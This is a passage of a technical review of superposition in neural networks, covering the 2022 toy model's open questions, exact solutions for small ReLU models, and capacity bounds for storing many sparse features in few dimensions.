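# Open questions from toy models of superposition and what became of them

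## The 2022 toy model and the questions it left

In research on neural networks, superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a text being in French or a patch of an image showing a wheel. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its outputs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data. They showed that these networks use superposition once features are rare enough, and partly explained why. The paper, written mostly by people at the AI company Anthropic, ends with fourteen open questions.

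### Why researchers suspected superposition

For each input, a network layer produces m numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with m axes. Many layers then apply a nonlinear function to each number separately. The simplest is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Researchers call the axes of such a layer neurons. A direction is an arrow in the space, and it generally mixes many axes. The field's working assumption is that features are directions. On this assumption, French text shifts the layer's activity along a "French" arrow, and the shift is larger when the feature is stronger. When several features are active, their shifts add. Projecting the activity onto a feature's arrow measures how strong that feature is.

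In the convenient case, each arrow lies along one axis and each neuron stands for one feature. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described many such neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1, including detectors for curves and for dog heads. They also described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite it show all three, with nothing in common between them. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they make analysis harder because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections. Neurons in language models are usually polysemantic. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half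 of their neuron's variance.

One circuit in InceptionV1 suggested a possible reason. A middle layer has a neuron that detects only cars, by responding to wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and the network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network could already tell cars from dogs in the middle layer, so a failure to separate them can't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues proposed that the mixing, which they called superposition, saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work by Arora and others on word embeddings (the vectors by which networks represent words), where the vector of a word with several senses may be a sum of one vector per sense.

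A space of m dimensions holds only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m, which leaves room for more features than dimensions. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, meaning that when one is active, it produces a false signal in the other's readout. If two features have directions of length one that are 72° apart, one active at strength 1 adds a false 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) to the other's readout. When features are rarely active, these false signals are also rare, and a nonlinear function can filter out the small ones.

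Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Its neurons then respond to both inputs, even though there are only two quantities to represent. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this example and lists nonlinear codes and brute memorisation as other causes of polysemantic neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the same point geometrically. Rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions away from the neuron axes makes the neurons polysemantic, but the features still don't overlap. They therefore define superposition without referring to neurons. Under their definition, the feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder, meaning one rule for reading features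 out of the layer, must recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Because polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### The ReLU output model

Testing the hypothesis directly requires a network whose features are known, and nobody can list the features of a real network. There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, which would include arbitrary mixtures like cat-plus-car. They also considered counting only properties that humans can understand, which would exclude properties a network might learn before people understand them. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.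 A toy model, here a very small network trained on artificial data, avoids the problem because each entry of the input vector is defined as a feature.

The main model in "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), the ReLU output model, compresses n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and is trained to reconstruct them.

Each input is a vector x of n numbers, one for each feature. It represents the activity of an imagined larger network that has a neuron for every feature. Each number is zero with probability 1−p and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. (In the 2022 paper, S is the probability of a zero, so p = 1−S.) The numbers are independent, and in most of the experiments they share the same p. A smaller p makes the features sparser, meaning they are active less often. On average, E = np features are active at once, so with 20 features and p = 0.05, the average is one.

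A matrix W with m rows and n columns then compresses the input:

h = Wx

Column i of this matrix, W_i, is the direction of feature i, and the hidden layer h is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by the feature's value. To reconstruct the input, the network uses the same matrix again, transposed, then adds a bias and applies ReLU:

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Because the network uses W twice, it decodes each feature along the same direction it used to encode it. In the n-by-n matrix WᵀW, the diagonal entry ‖W_i‖² is the strength with which feature i contributes to its own output (about 1 if the network represents the feature, about 0 if it ignores it). The off-diagonal entries, W_i·W_j, are interference between features. The bias can supply the average value, p/2, for an ignored feature, which is the best guess without information about that feature. For a represented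 feature, a negative bias removes small false outputs.

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction, weighted by feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x_i')²

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i, which reflects that some features are more useful than others. For example, a classifier that must separate many breeds of dog needs a detector for floppy ears more than one for some rare texture. The set-up does not prescribe how many features to keep or whether their directions may overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) still treats this set-up, with its mean squared error, as the mainstream approach.

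The natural comparison is a linear model, identical except that it lacks the ReLU. Adapting an earlier analysis of linear networks by Saxe and others, Elhage and colleagues found that its loss behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full strength. The second grows with any overlap between directions, positive or negative. The gain from representing more features never outweighs the penalty for overlap, so at every level of sparsity the best linear solution gives each of the m most important features its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and drops the rest. Principal component analysis similarly keeps only the main axes of variation in a data set.

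ReLU changes the second sum. When p is small, nearly all inputs have either no active feature or one, and for a single feature active at value 1 the loss is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)²

With the bias at zero, ReLU sets the false reading from a negative overlap to zero, so it no longer causes any error. Suppose two features share one dimension, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8, the raw readings are 0.8 and −0.8, and the output is (0.8, 0), which is exactly right. If both are active, at 0.8 and 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), which is badly wrong for both. At p = 0.05, exactly one feature is active in 9.5% of inputs and both are active in 0.25%, so the network does much better by sharing the dimension. Shi and colleagues state that, as two features in one dimension get sparser, a ReLU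 readout recovers nearly all of the variance of each, while the best linear score is one half.

Trained networks behave this way. With n = 20, m = 5 and importance falling as 0.7^i, the ReLU output model behaves like the linear one when every feature is always active. As p falls, it first stores some of the less important features in opposite pairs like the one above, then the more important ones begin to overlap too, until all of them do. A run with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave essentially the same results, apart from scale. In the paper's smallest illustration, five features of differing importance share two dimensions. When the features are dense, the model represents only two, at right angles. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind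 and OpenAI reproduced the basic results from an early draft using their own code, so the results are unlikely to be a quirk of one implementation.

### Fractions of a dimension

If two features share one dimension, each seems to have half of it. Elhage and colleagues turned this into a measure, feature dimensionality:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator counts how many features share its direction. The score is 1 for a feature with its own direction and 0 for one the network ignores.

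For the opposite pair, W_1 = 1 and W_2 = −1. The numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so D = 1/2.

In a regular pentagon of unit arrows in the plane, each arrow has two neighbours at 72° and two far arrows at 144°. The squared cosines are about 0.095 and 0.655, so the denominator is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, and D = 1/2.5 = 2/5. The pentagon also shows why the bias is useful. ReLU sets the negative readings from the far arrows to zero, but the neighbours produce a false reading of +0.31. The trained network reduces this with a slightly negative bias, and lengthens its arrows to compensate because the bias also lowers the true value.

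In both cases the fractions add up to the number of dimensions: 2 × 1/2 = 1 and 5 × 2/5 = 2. Elhage and colleagues noticed this in trained networks but did not derive it. Fred Zhang, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained it in a comment they published with the web version. His explanation uses the leverage score from linear algebra, which for a column W_i is the largest share it can have of the total Σ_j (W_j·u)² along any single direction u. The leverage scores of the columns of W add up to its rank, normally m. D_i is the share W_i has when u points along W_i, so it can't exceed the leverage score, and the dimensionalities can't add up to more than m. They add up to m when the arrows spread evenly, because the total is then the same for every direction u. In larger trained networks the values of D_i cluster at a few fractions, which correspond to regular geometric shapes.

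### The fourteen questions

The paper gives its questions as one unsorted list. In plain words, and sorted by subject, four of them concern when superposition occurs and how much fits:

1. Can anyone solve a model of superposition exactly, with a formula for the best weights? Linear networks allow it. For the ReLU output model the authors had made some progress with two features in one dimension, and Tom McGrath of DeepMind had gone further in a comment.
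2. How many features should one expect a network to hold? Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries, supplies a ceiling. As adapted in the paper, m must be at least of the order of np·log(1/p). At a fixed p the number of features then grows only in proportion to m, but the ceiling rises steeply as p falls. The authors hoped for something tighter.
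3. As sparsity and importance vary, the toy network switches abruptly between ignoring a feature, overlapping it with others and giving it a dimension of its own, which the authors drew as a phase diagram. Compressed sensing has abrupt thresholds too, between vectors one can recover and vectors one can't. Are the two connected?
4. Does superposition go away if networks simply get big enough, or does it stay a constant share of the represented features, or even grow? What would have to be true of importance and sparsity in each case?

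Two more are about the shape of the code and about features that depend on one another:

5. What changes when features are not independent? Can a network pack features more tightly if they tend not to occur together?
6. Can networks make good use of nonlinear representations, in which a feature is not a direction at all? The authors suspected that networks mostly avoid them, and suggested looking at autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input) with several layers on each side of a very narrow middle.

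Computation gets a single entry, though it bundles several questions:

7. To what extent can a network do useful work on features while they are in superposition? The paper had one example, a small network that learned to take the absolute values of more inputs than it had neurons. Is this typical or a curiosity? Which functions allow it, and must the computation itself have a sparse structure?

The remaining seven deal with realism, measurement and control:

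8. How realistic are the toy models, and how could anyone tell?
9. Is there a statistical test that detects superposition?
10. Can one estimate how importance and sparsity are distributed over the features of a real network? The authors imagined training networks of several sizes, or with varying amounts of regularisation, and inferring the curves from the losses and from how rarely neurons fire.
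11. Are these the right quantities to measure? What is the most principled definition of superposition, or of polysemanticity?
12. How much do polysemantic neurons matter? If some percentage of the neurons are cleanly interpretable, how much of the network does a person who understands them understand?
13. How does superposition relate to non-robust features, the patterns that help a classifier but that a tiny alteration of the input can disturb? Perhaps they are a by-product of superposition.
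14. How can one control whether superposition happens? The authors thought this the most important question in practice. They named three promising levers: a penalty on the total size of the activations, training on inputs designed to cause errors, and a different activation function.

### What the authors expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues guessed that superposition itself would generalise to real networks, along with the coexistence of clean and polysemantic neurons and perhaps the link to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors). They were much less certain about the geometry and how the networks learn over time. They said the geometric results seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance that these were partly peculiar to the toy model.

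Their reason was that the toy models agree with earlier observations of real networks. Polysemantic neurons exist, often in the same layer as neurons that respond to a single feature. In InceptionV1 they become more common in later layers, where features are more specific and so presumably rarer. Neurons in the early layers of language models are extremely polysemantic, as one would expect if those layers distinguish rare cases such as the word "die" in English, German and Dutch. This evidence is fairly weak, because all four observations concern polysemantic neurons, which have other possible causes, and all were made before anyone trained the toy models. The observations also bear less on the ReLU output model than on the absolute-value network, because the ReLU output model's hidden layer has no neurons in the strict sense. Rotating all its feature vectors together leaves WᵀW, and therefore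 the network's behaviour, unchanged.

### Nanda's list of problems

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, soon turned questions like these into exercises in a list of 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability, graded by difficulty for newcomers. In the chapter on superposition, Nanda draws two distinctions that the 2022 paper left mostly implicit.

One distinction is between storing features in superposition and computing them in superposition. Bottleneck superposition occurs when a network already has its features, squeezes them linearly into a smaller space and later expands them again, as the ReLU output model does. Nanda argued that this also happens in the residual stream of a language model, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, since GPT-2 Small distinguishes about 50,000 tokens in a stream of 768 dimensions. Neuron superposition occurs just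 after a nonlinear function, when the network has computed more features than it has neurons. Nanda considered this kind more important and more confusing, since nonlinear functions make interference much worse and it isn't obvious that a network gains by it. Mixing up the two causes practical problems. In an early experiment of Nanda's, the ReLU was on the hidden layer instead of the output. The network made the hidden layer linear again by learning a large positive bias there, so that the ReLU never cut anything off, and a large negative bias at the output to cancel it.

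The other distinction is between alternating and simultaneous interference, which can occur when two features, A and B, share a direction. In alternating interference, only A is active, and the network has to detect that B is absent while still measuring A. In simultaneous interference, both are active, and the network has to recover both. The opposite pair W = [1, −1] handles the alternating case perfectly but fails in the simultaneous one, and Nanda observed the same in the toy models generally. If the features are independent and each is active with probability p, the alternating case has probability of about 2p and the simultaneous case p², so for small p the failure adds little to the loss. Whether any network learns to handle simultaneous interference was listed as an open problem for both toy and real models.

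Other entries vary the toy set-up by making active features always equal 1, replacing absolute value with the AND or OR of pairs of inputs, or swapping squared error for the loss used in classification. Several carry predictions over to language models. GPT-2 needs to know the position of every token, so the toy model implies that positional information should get its own dimensions, and one question is whether it does. Others are whether the residual stream contains opposite pairs, and whether superposition would disappear in a one-layer language model with a hundred times as many neurons as residual dimensions. One entry is just to pick a question from the end of the 2022 paper and make progress on it.

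In July 2024 Nanda marked the list as fairly out of date and stopped recommending it as a source of problems, mainly because it leaves out sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The interpretability team at Apollo Research, in its own list of project ideas, credited Nanda's list with helping many people into the field but thought many of its problems were no longer at the research frontier.

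## Exact solutions for very small models

The first of the fourteen questions was whether anyone can solve a model of superposition exactly. The answer is close to yes for the ReLU output model with two features and one dimension, and most of the work is school algebra. Larger versions have only partial answers, but a related model with a different activation function has a full solution.

### Two features in one dimension

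Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, with the inputs drawn as in the 2022 paper. We fix the bias at zero and allow only the weights 0, 1 and −1 to keep the algebra short. Elhage and colleagues compared three ways of using the single dimension: W = [1, 0] drops the second feature, W = [0, 1] drops the first, and W = [1, −1] stores both in opposite directions.

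If the network drops the second feature, its output for that feature is always zero and the squared error is the feature's value squared. The average square of a uniform number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, and the feature is active with probability p, so

cost of dropping the second feature = I·p/3

Dropping the first costs p/3 by the same reasoning.

The opposite pair makes no error unless both features are active, which has probability p². Call the larger value a and the smaller b. The output is a − b for the larger feature and 0 for the smaller, so both outputs are too low by b. The average square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is ∫ 2(1−t)t² dt = 1/6, with t running from 0 to 1, and therefore

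cost of sharing = (1 + I)·p²/6

Sharing beats dropping the second feature when p < 2I/(1+I), and it beats dropping the first when p < 2/(1+I). It is the best of the three when both hold:

p < 2·min(1, I)/(1 + I)

For I = 0.1 this gives p < 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. At p = 0.1, dropping the weak feature gives a loss of 0.0033 and sharing gives 0.0018. At p = 0.3 the losses are 0.0100 and 0.0165, so dropping it is better. The threshold is the same for I = 10, except that the first feature is now the weak one. With equal importance the threshold is 1, so sharing gives the lower loss for any p below 1.

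That last result depends on the values being spread out. Shi and colleagues work the same example with features that are either 0 or 1. Dropping a feature then gives a loss of p and sharing gives a loss of 2p², so sharing is better only when p is below 1/2. When two equal values collide, they cancel completely and the network loses both, whereas with spread-out values each output is off by only the smaller value.

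The switch is abrupt because the loss from dropping a feature is linear in p, while the loss from sharing is quadratic. The best solution is whichever has the lower loss, so the best second weight jumps from 0 to −1 where the two curves cross. The lowest achievable loss is continuous at the crossing, but its slope changes suddenly. For I = 0.1, the slope is 0.067 just below the crossing and 0.033 just above it. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. Elhage and colleagues also trained ten networks at each setting, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. The trained networks showed the same kind of switch.

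The same losses apply to three features in two dimensions, if two of them have importance 1 and the third has importance I. Pairing the third with one of the others gives a loss of (1+I)p²/6. Pairing the other two, which leaves the third a dimension to itself, gives a loss of p²/3. So the third feature gets its own dimension once I exceeds 1. Below that, the model either pairs it or drops it, and the threshold between the two is the same as before. This comparison leaves out the arrangement in which all three features share the plane as a triangle.

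### McGrath's exact loss

Allowing only three values for the weights leaves out some of the solutions. In the comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath calculated the complete expected-loss surface over the two weights, still without a bias. He wrote each feature's distribution as a spike at zero plus a flat part. He then removed the ReLU by integrating only over the inputs for which its argument is positive, much as the derivation above treats the larger and smaller values separately. The remaining integrals are easy to evaluate.

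The loss surface has a minimum that the three candidates miss. When features are common and both matter, the best weights can both be near 1/√2, so that the network adds the two features and outputs half the sum for each. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. With equal importance, its loss is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the opposite pair's p²/3 once p exceeds 4/7 (about 0.57). When both features are always active, the losses are 0.083 and 0.333 respectively. The earlier result that equally important features should always share the dimension as opposites was an artefact of considering too few candidates.

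However, the confused solution has an advantage because the network has no bias. A network with a bias can drop one feature and output that feature's average, p/2, instead, which also gives a loss of exactly p/3 − p²/4.

McGrath also found that the best weights are often some way from 0, 1 and −1, and that they move smoothly between some settings as sparsity changes. This explains why the diagram from trained networks looked blurred around the point where its three regions meet. But the change from opposites to the confused solution appears to be a jump.

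At some settings the loss surface has two separate minima, even after counting W and −W as the same solution. Near a transition, a much smaller range of starting weights can lead to the better minimum than to the worse one, so an exact formula for the loss doesn't determine which solution a trained network will reach. McGrath suggested that larger models might also have competing minima, which could explain the sudden drops in loss that Elhage and colleagues saw during training.

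### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated superposition as a budgeting problem. They defined the capacity of a feature as

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

This is the feature dimensionality D_i in another form: since ‖W_i‖Ŵ_i = W_i, multiplying the top and bottom of D_i by ‖W_i‖² gives C_i.

Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities sum to at most m. Suppose that extra capacity never increases the loss, and that every division within these limits is achieved by some matrix W. Then in the best division, all features that get part of a dimension have the same marginal benefit, meaning the reduction in loss from a little more capacity. If two of them differed, moving capacity to the one with the higher marginal benefit would lower the loss. A feature gets nothing if its marginal benefit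 is below the common level even at zero capacity, and a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is still above the common level at a capacity of 1.

Whether features share dimensions depends on how the marginal benefit of capacity changes as a feature receives more of it. If the marginal benefit falls, the best allocation spreads capacity over several features. If it rises, the best allocation gives each feature a capacity of either 0 or 1, and there is no superposition.

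To get a complete solution, Scherlis and colleagues changed the task. Their target is a single number, y = Σ_i v_i x_i², where v_i plays the role of importance. The network has m neurons, fewer than there are features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The output is the sum of the neurons plus a bias. The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the expected loss at the best bias is

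(k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

Here k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of an input, which is large when a distribution has heavy tails. A bell curve has k = 3. A feature that is zero with probability 1−p and otherwise uniform on an interval centred on zero has k = 9/(5p), so sparser features have heavier tails. As k grows, the first sum matters more relative to the interference in the second.

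By the definition of capacity, Σ_j (W_i·W_j)² equals ‖W_i‖⁴/C_i. The interference therefore splits into one term per feature, and the marginal benefit of capacity for a feature, 2‖W_i‖⁴/C_i², involves no other feature. For k > 3 the best division is

C_i = (k−1)/(k−3) · v_i/λ − 2/(k−3)

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The number λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to m. For k ≤ 3, which for these inputs means p ≥ 0.6, the m features with the largest v_i get a dimension each and the network drops the rest.

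With two features and one neuron at p = 0.1, k = 18. If both features have v = 1, each gets half the dimension. If the second has v = 0.5, it gets about 0.29 and the first gets 0.71. The second gets nothing once its v falls below 2/17, or about 0.12. Its share shrinks gradually to zero, whereas in the three-candidate comparison above it drops abruptly from 1/2 to 0.

This answer is exact for unequal importance and any n and m, but the task is easier than the ReLU output model's because the model outputs one number and doesn't have to identify which features were active.

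Scherlis and colleagues then trained both their model and the ReLU output model with squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed version of ReLU) as activation functions. Their own model's phase diagram was similar for all three, with an abrupt switch for dense features and a gradual one for sparse features. The ReLU output model had a wider region where features shared dimensions, and in much of it capacity stayed close to 1/2, presumably because the features formed opposite pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could share its dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. That didn't happen with six features in five dimensions, or in the quadratic model. The boundaries of a phase diagram therefore depend on the activation function and the task as well as the data.

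One of their theorems holds for any loss. If the capacities add up to exactly m, the features fall into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, and within each group the vectors spread evenly over all directions. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) reach essentially the same result in *Spectral Superposition* by studying the matrix WWᵀ. When the capacities add up to m, each feature vector must be an eigenvector of this matrix, and the groups are its eigenspaces. The same study also measured the total capacity in 3,200 training runs of the ReLU output model with 1,024 equally important features, and found it close to m throughout, with a slight shortfall for very sparse features. The theorem therefore describes what follows when the total is m, but the evidence that the best solutions reach this total comes from trained networks.

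### Polygons in two dimensions

With two hidden dimensions, we can draw the feature vectors as arrows in a plane. Chen, Lau and colleagues found a closed formula for the loss of the ReLU output model with two or more hidden dimensions, for any W and b, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). The formula holds in the limit of extreme sparsity, where exactly one feature is active in every input.

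For two dimensions, they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of this loss, meaning the slope there is zero in every direction. The network drops any features left over. A critical point may be a minimum or a saddle, where training slows down and then moves on. For more than eight features, they conjecture that the regular polygon using all n features is a critical point when n is a multiple of 4 and not otherwise.

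The formula also gives the best arrow length and bias for each shape. For a square, the length is 1 and the bias is 0. For a pentagon, they are 1.170 and −0.282, so a feature with a value of 1 produces an output of 1.09 for itself and 0.14 for each of its two neighbours. For a hexagon, they are 1.321 and −0.618.

With six features, a pentagon that drops the sixth has a loss of 0.0687 and a hexagon has 0.0482. The hexagon is better, but that doesn't mean a network will find it. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of learning from a limited number N of training examples. Bayesian learning gives every setting of the weights a probability according to how well it fits the examples and how plausible it was beforehand. A region of weight space around a given polygon then has a score of roughly

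N·L + λ log N

plus a constant, and the lowest score wins. L is the loss, and λ (no relation to the λ in the capacity formula) is the local learning coefficient, a measure of how precisely the weights must be set to achieve that loss. The pentagon has λ = 7 and the hexagon 8.5. In the pentagon, the dropped feature's two weights and its bias can vary over a range without changing the loss, and each of these three free parameters lowers λ by 1/2.

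With few examples, the pentagon is more probable because so many settings of the weights produce it. As the number of examples grows, the loss term outweighs this advantage. The theory predicts that the change from pentagon to hexagon happens at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues drew random samples from the Bayesian distribution, it happened between 600 and 700.

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, instead moved through a series of plateaus in runs that started near a square and used 1,000 examples. The loss stayed nearly constant while the weights were close to one critical point, then fell quickly as they moved to the next. Typical runs went from variants of the square to a pentagon, and then to a pentagon with a small positive bias for the dropped feature. Chen and colleagues never saw a run go from a pentagon to a hexagon, although 1,000 examples is enough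 to make the hexagon more probable under the Bayesian distribution.

Bayesian learning compares all regions of weight space, however far apart they are, while gradient descent moves between them in small steps and may have to cross a region of high loss. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed only a one-way link, in which each transition seen in training has a Bayesian counterpart but some Bayesian transitions never occur in training. Their analysis covered only models with six features in two dimensions. It supported the proposal for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two.

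### Results from 2026 and the unsolved cases

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) calculated the loss, for general n and m, of a ReLU output model that represents m features without overlap and uses biases to output the average of each of the others. If features have equal importance and values uniform between 0 and 1, each dropped feature adds p/3 − p²/4 to the loss. Storing a dropped feature as the opposite of a represented one removes that term but adds q/3, where q is the probability that both are active.

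If the features are independent, q = p² and sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7. So for sparse features of equal importance, no solution without superposition is optimal, whatever n and m are. This argument doesn't show which solution is optimal. Guo and colleagues' results on that question are mostly approximate and concern large models, where they find a transition from representing some features to representing all of them.

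The comparison also applies to dependent features. If two features never occur together, q = 0 and storing them as opposites causes no error, but if they always occur together, q = p and sharing is the worse option. This covers only a single pair and leaves open how best to arrange many features with a realistic pattern of dependence.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, replaced ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and proved upper and lower bounds on the best loss. Their inputs are symmetric around zero and equally important, and the network has no bias. They measure how much a network reduces the loss compared with always outputting zero. Without superposition, the best reduction is of order p·m. It is of order p·m^r when the activation function is the power r, there are more than m^r features, and p is below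 about 1/m^r. For the cube and ten dimensions, this is about 100 times the reduction without superposition, up to a constant that the proof doesn't determine. For less sparse features, the upper and lower bounds no longer match, and the true value is unknown.

The lower bound uses feature directions built from finite fields, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent finds such structured directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* derives an exact threshold for feature directions that all overlap equally, considering only which features are active.

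None of these results gives a formula for the best weights and biases of the ReLU output model at general n and m, even when all features are independent and equally important. With unequal importance, the exact results are McGrath's loss for two features in one dimension and the solution of the quadratic model.

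## Theory for large numbers of features

When a model has thousands of features, no single weight matters much, so averages over many weights are enough to estimate how many features fit and how large the errors are. These estimates are relevant to two of the fourteen questions: how many features a network should hold, and whether the toy model's phase changes are connected to the thresholds of compressed sensing.

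### How small the overlaps can be

Take n feature directions of length one in m dimensions, with n larger than m. The Welch bound limits how close they can come to being perpendicular. The overlap matrix WᵀW has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The squares of all its entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, and is then n²/m. Removing the n diagonal entries and dividing by the number of remaining ones, n(n−1), gives

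average squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

When n is much larger than m, this is about 1/m, so a typical overlap is at least about 1/√m, however many features there are. With 265 dimensions, this lower bound is about 0.06, whether there are ten thousand features or a million.

The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average. Three arrows at 120° in a plane reach this limit, since each pair overlaps by −1/2, which squares to the 1/4 given by the formula. Mathematicians call arrangements in which every pair has the smallest possible overlap equiangular tight frames. They exist only for some values of n and m.

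Random directions have nearly the same average overlap, but their worst pair overlaps more. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections, implies that a width m of order log(n)/μ² is enough to keep every overlap among n directions below μ. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove a version in which each coordinate is plus or minus 1/√m with equal probability. For μ = 0.1, 10,000 of these directions have at least an even chance of meeting the limit in about 3,800 dimensions, and a million have the same chance in about 5,700. Noga Alon proved that no other arrangement can manage with far fewer dimensions.

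### The width each readout needs

Small pairwise overlaps alone don't determine how many features fit, because several features (k of them) are active in a single input and their false signals add up. Garg and colleagues separate two assumptions, which researchers often merge, that a layer stores its features linearly, as h = Wx, and that a linear map can read them back.

Suppose one linear map must recover every feature to within ε, whichever k features are active and whatever values between −1 and 1 they take. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k false signals can't add up to more than ε. Setting μ = ε/k in the result for random directions gives a sufficient width of order

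k² log(n)/ε²

The width therefore grows with the square of the number of *active* features, but only with the logarithm of the total number.

Garg and colleagues also proved that one can't do much better. For fixed ε and n large enough compared with k, the width must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(n/k). If the layer is narrower, Alon's theorem implies that every group of about n/(4k) features contains a pair that interfere by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then shows that such pairs are common enough for some feature to receive that much interference from each of 2k others. At least k of these interfering signals have the same sign, so activating k of the features that produce them shifts the reading by more than ε.

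In this proof, the network can store a feature along one direction and read it along another. Each readout direction must be nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the other features, but the storage directions can be almost parallel to one another. For example, adding the same long vector to every storage direction, and a second long vector nearly perpendicular to the first to every readout direction, hardly changes the readings. This freedom disappears if all the vectors have length close to 1.

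Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear map doesn't help much either. For features that are either 0 or 1, Garg and colleagues proved the same lower bound for any readout that applies an increasing activation function to each reading separately. A readout that considers all the features together can do far better. The standard method of compressed sensing looks at every vector x' that could have produced the hidden layer, meaning Wx' = h, and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. For a suitable W, this recovers every input with k active features exactly, at a width of order

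k log(n/k)

With a million features and five active, k² log n is about 345 and k log(n/k) is about 61, ignoring constants. With 10,000 features and 50 active, they are about 23,000 and 265. The k² log n guarantee for linear readouts is useless in the second case, because 10,000 dimensions are enough to give each feature its own dimension.

### Worst cases and typical inputs

Shi and colleagues point out that capacity bounds that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, permitted errors or distributions of feature values. The k² bound applies to the worst combination of features, and typical inputs are much easier.

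*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* illustrates the difference with 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged as an equiangular tight frame so that every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. If k features are active at value 1, the reading of an inactive feature can be as high as k/7, and the reading of an active one as low as 1 − (k−1)/7. A threshold is certain to separate them only if k/7 is less than 1 − (k−1)/7, which allows at most three active features. For n features in m dimensions, with n much larger than m, the limit is about √m/2. But the paper also shows an input with six active features that a threshold reads correctly in the same 50-feature frame, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

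This cancellation is normal when the active features are random. The false signals then add up like the steps of a random walk, to about √(k/m), but they can reach k/√m in the worst case. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* proves that one ReLU step identifies all the active features with high probability if the average number active is well below m/log n and the directions are evenly spread with small overlaps. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes a set of k active features before drawing the directions at random. A width of order k log n is then enough for a linear readout to succeed on that set with high probability, though the same directions may fail on other sets.

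The constants in these guarantees are large. With 10,000 features, 50 of them active, Vompa's formula requires about 4,900 dimensions for a reading error below 1/2 and a 10% chance of failure, even without noise.

### The average error of a large toy model

Training minimises a toy model's average squared error, so the trained model can still make some mistakes. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) calculated this error for a large number of equally important and equally frequent features, using a model with separate encoding and decoding matrices.

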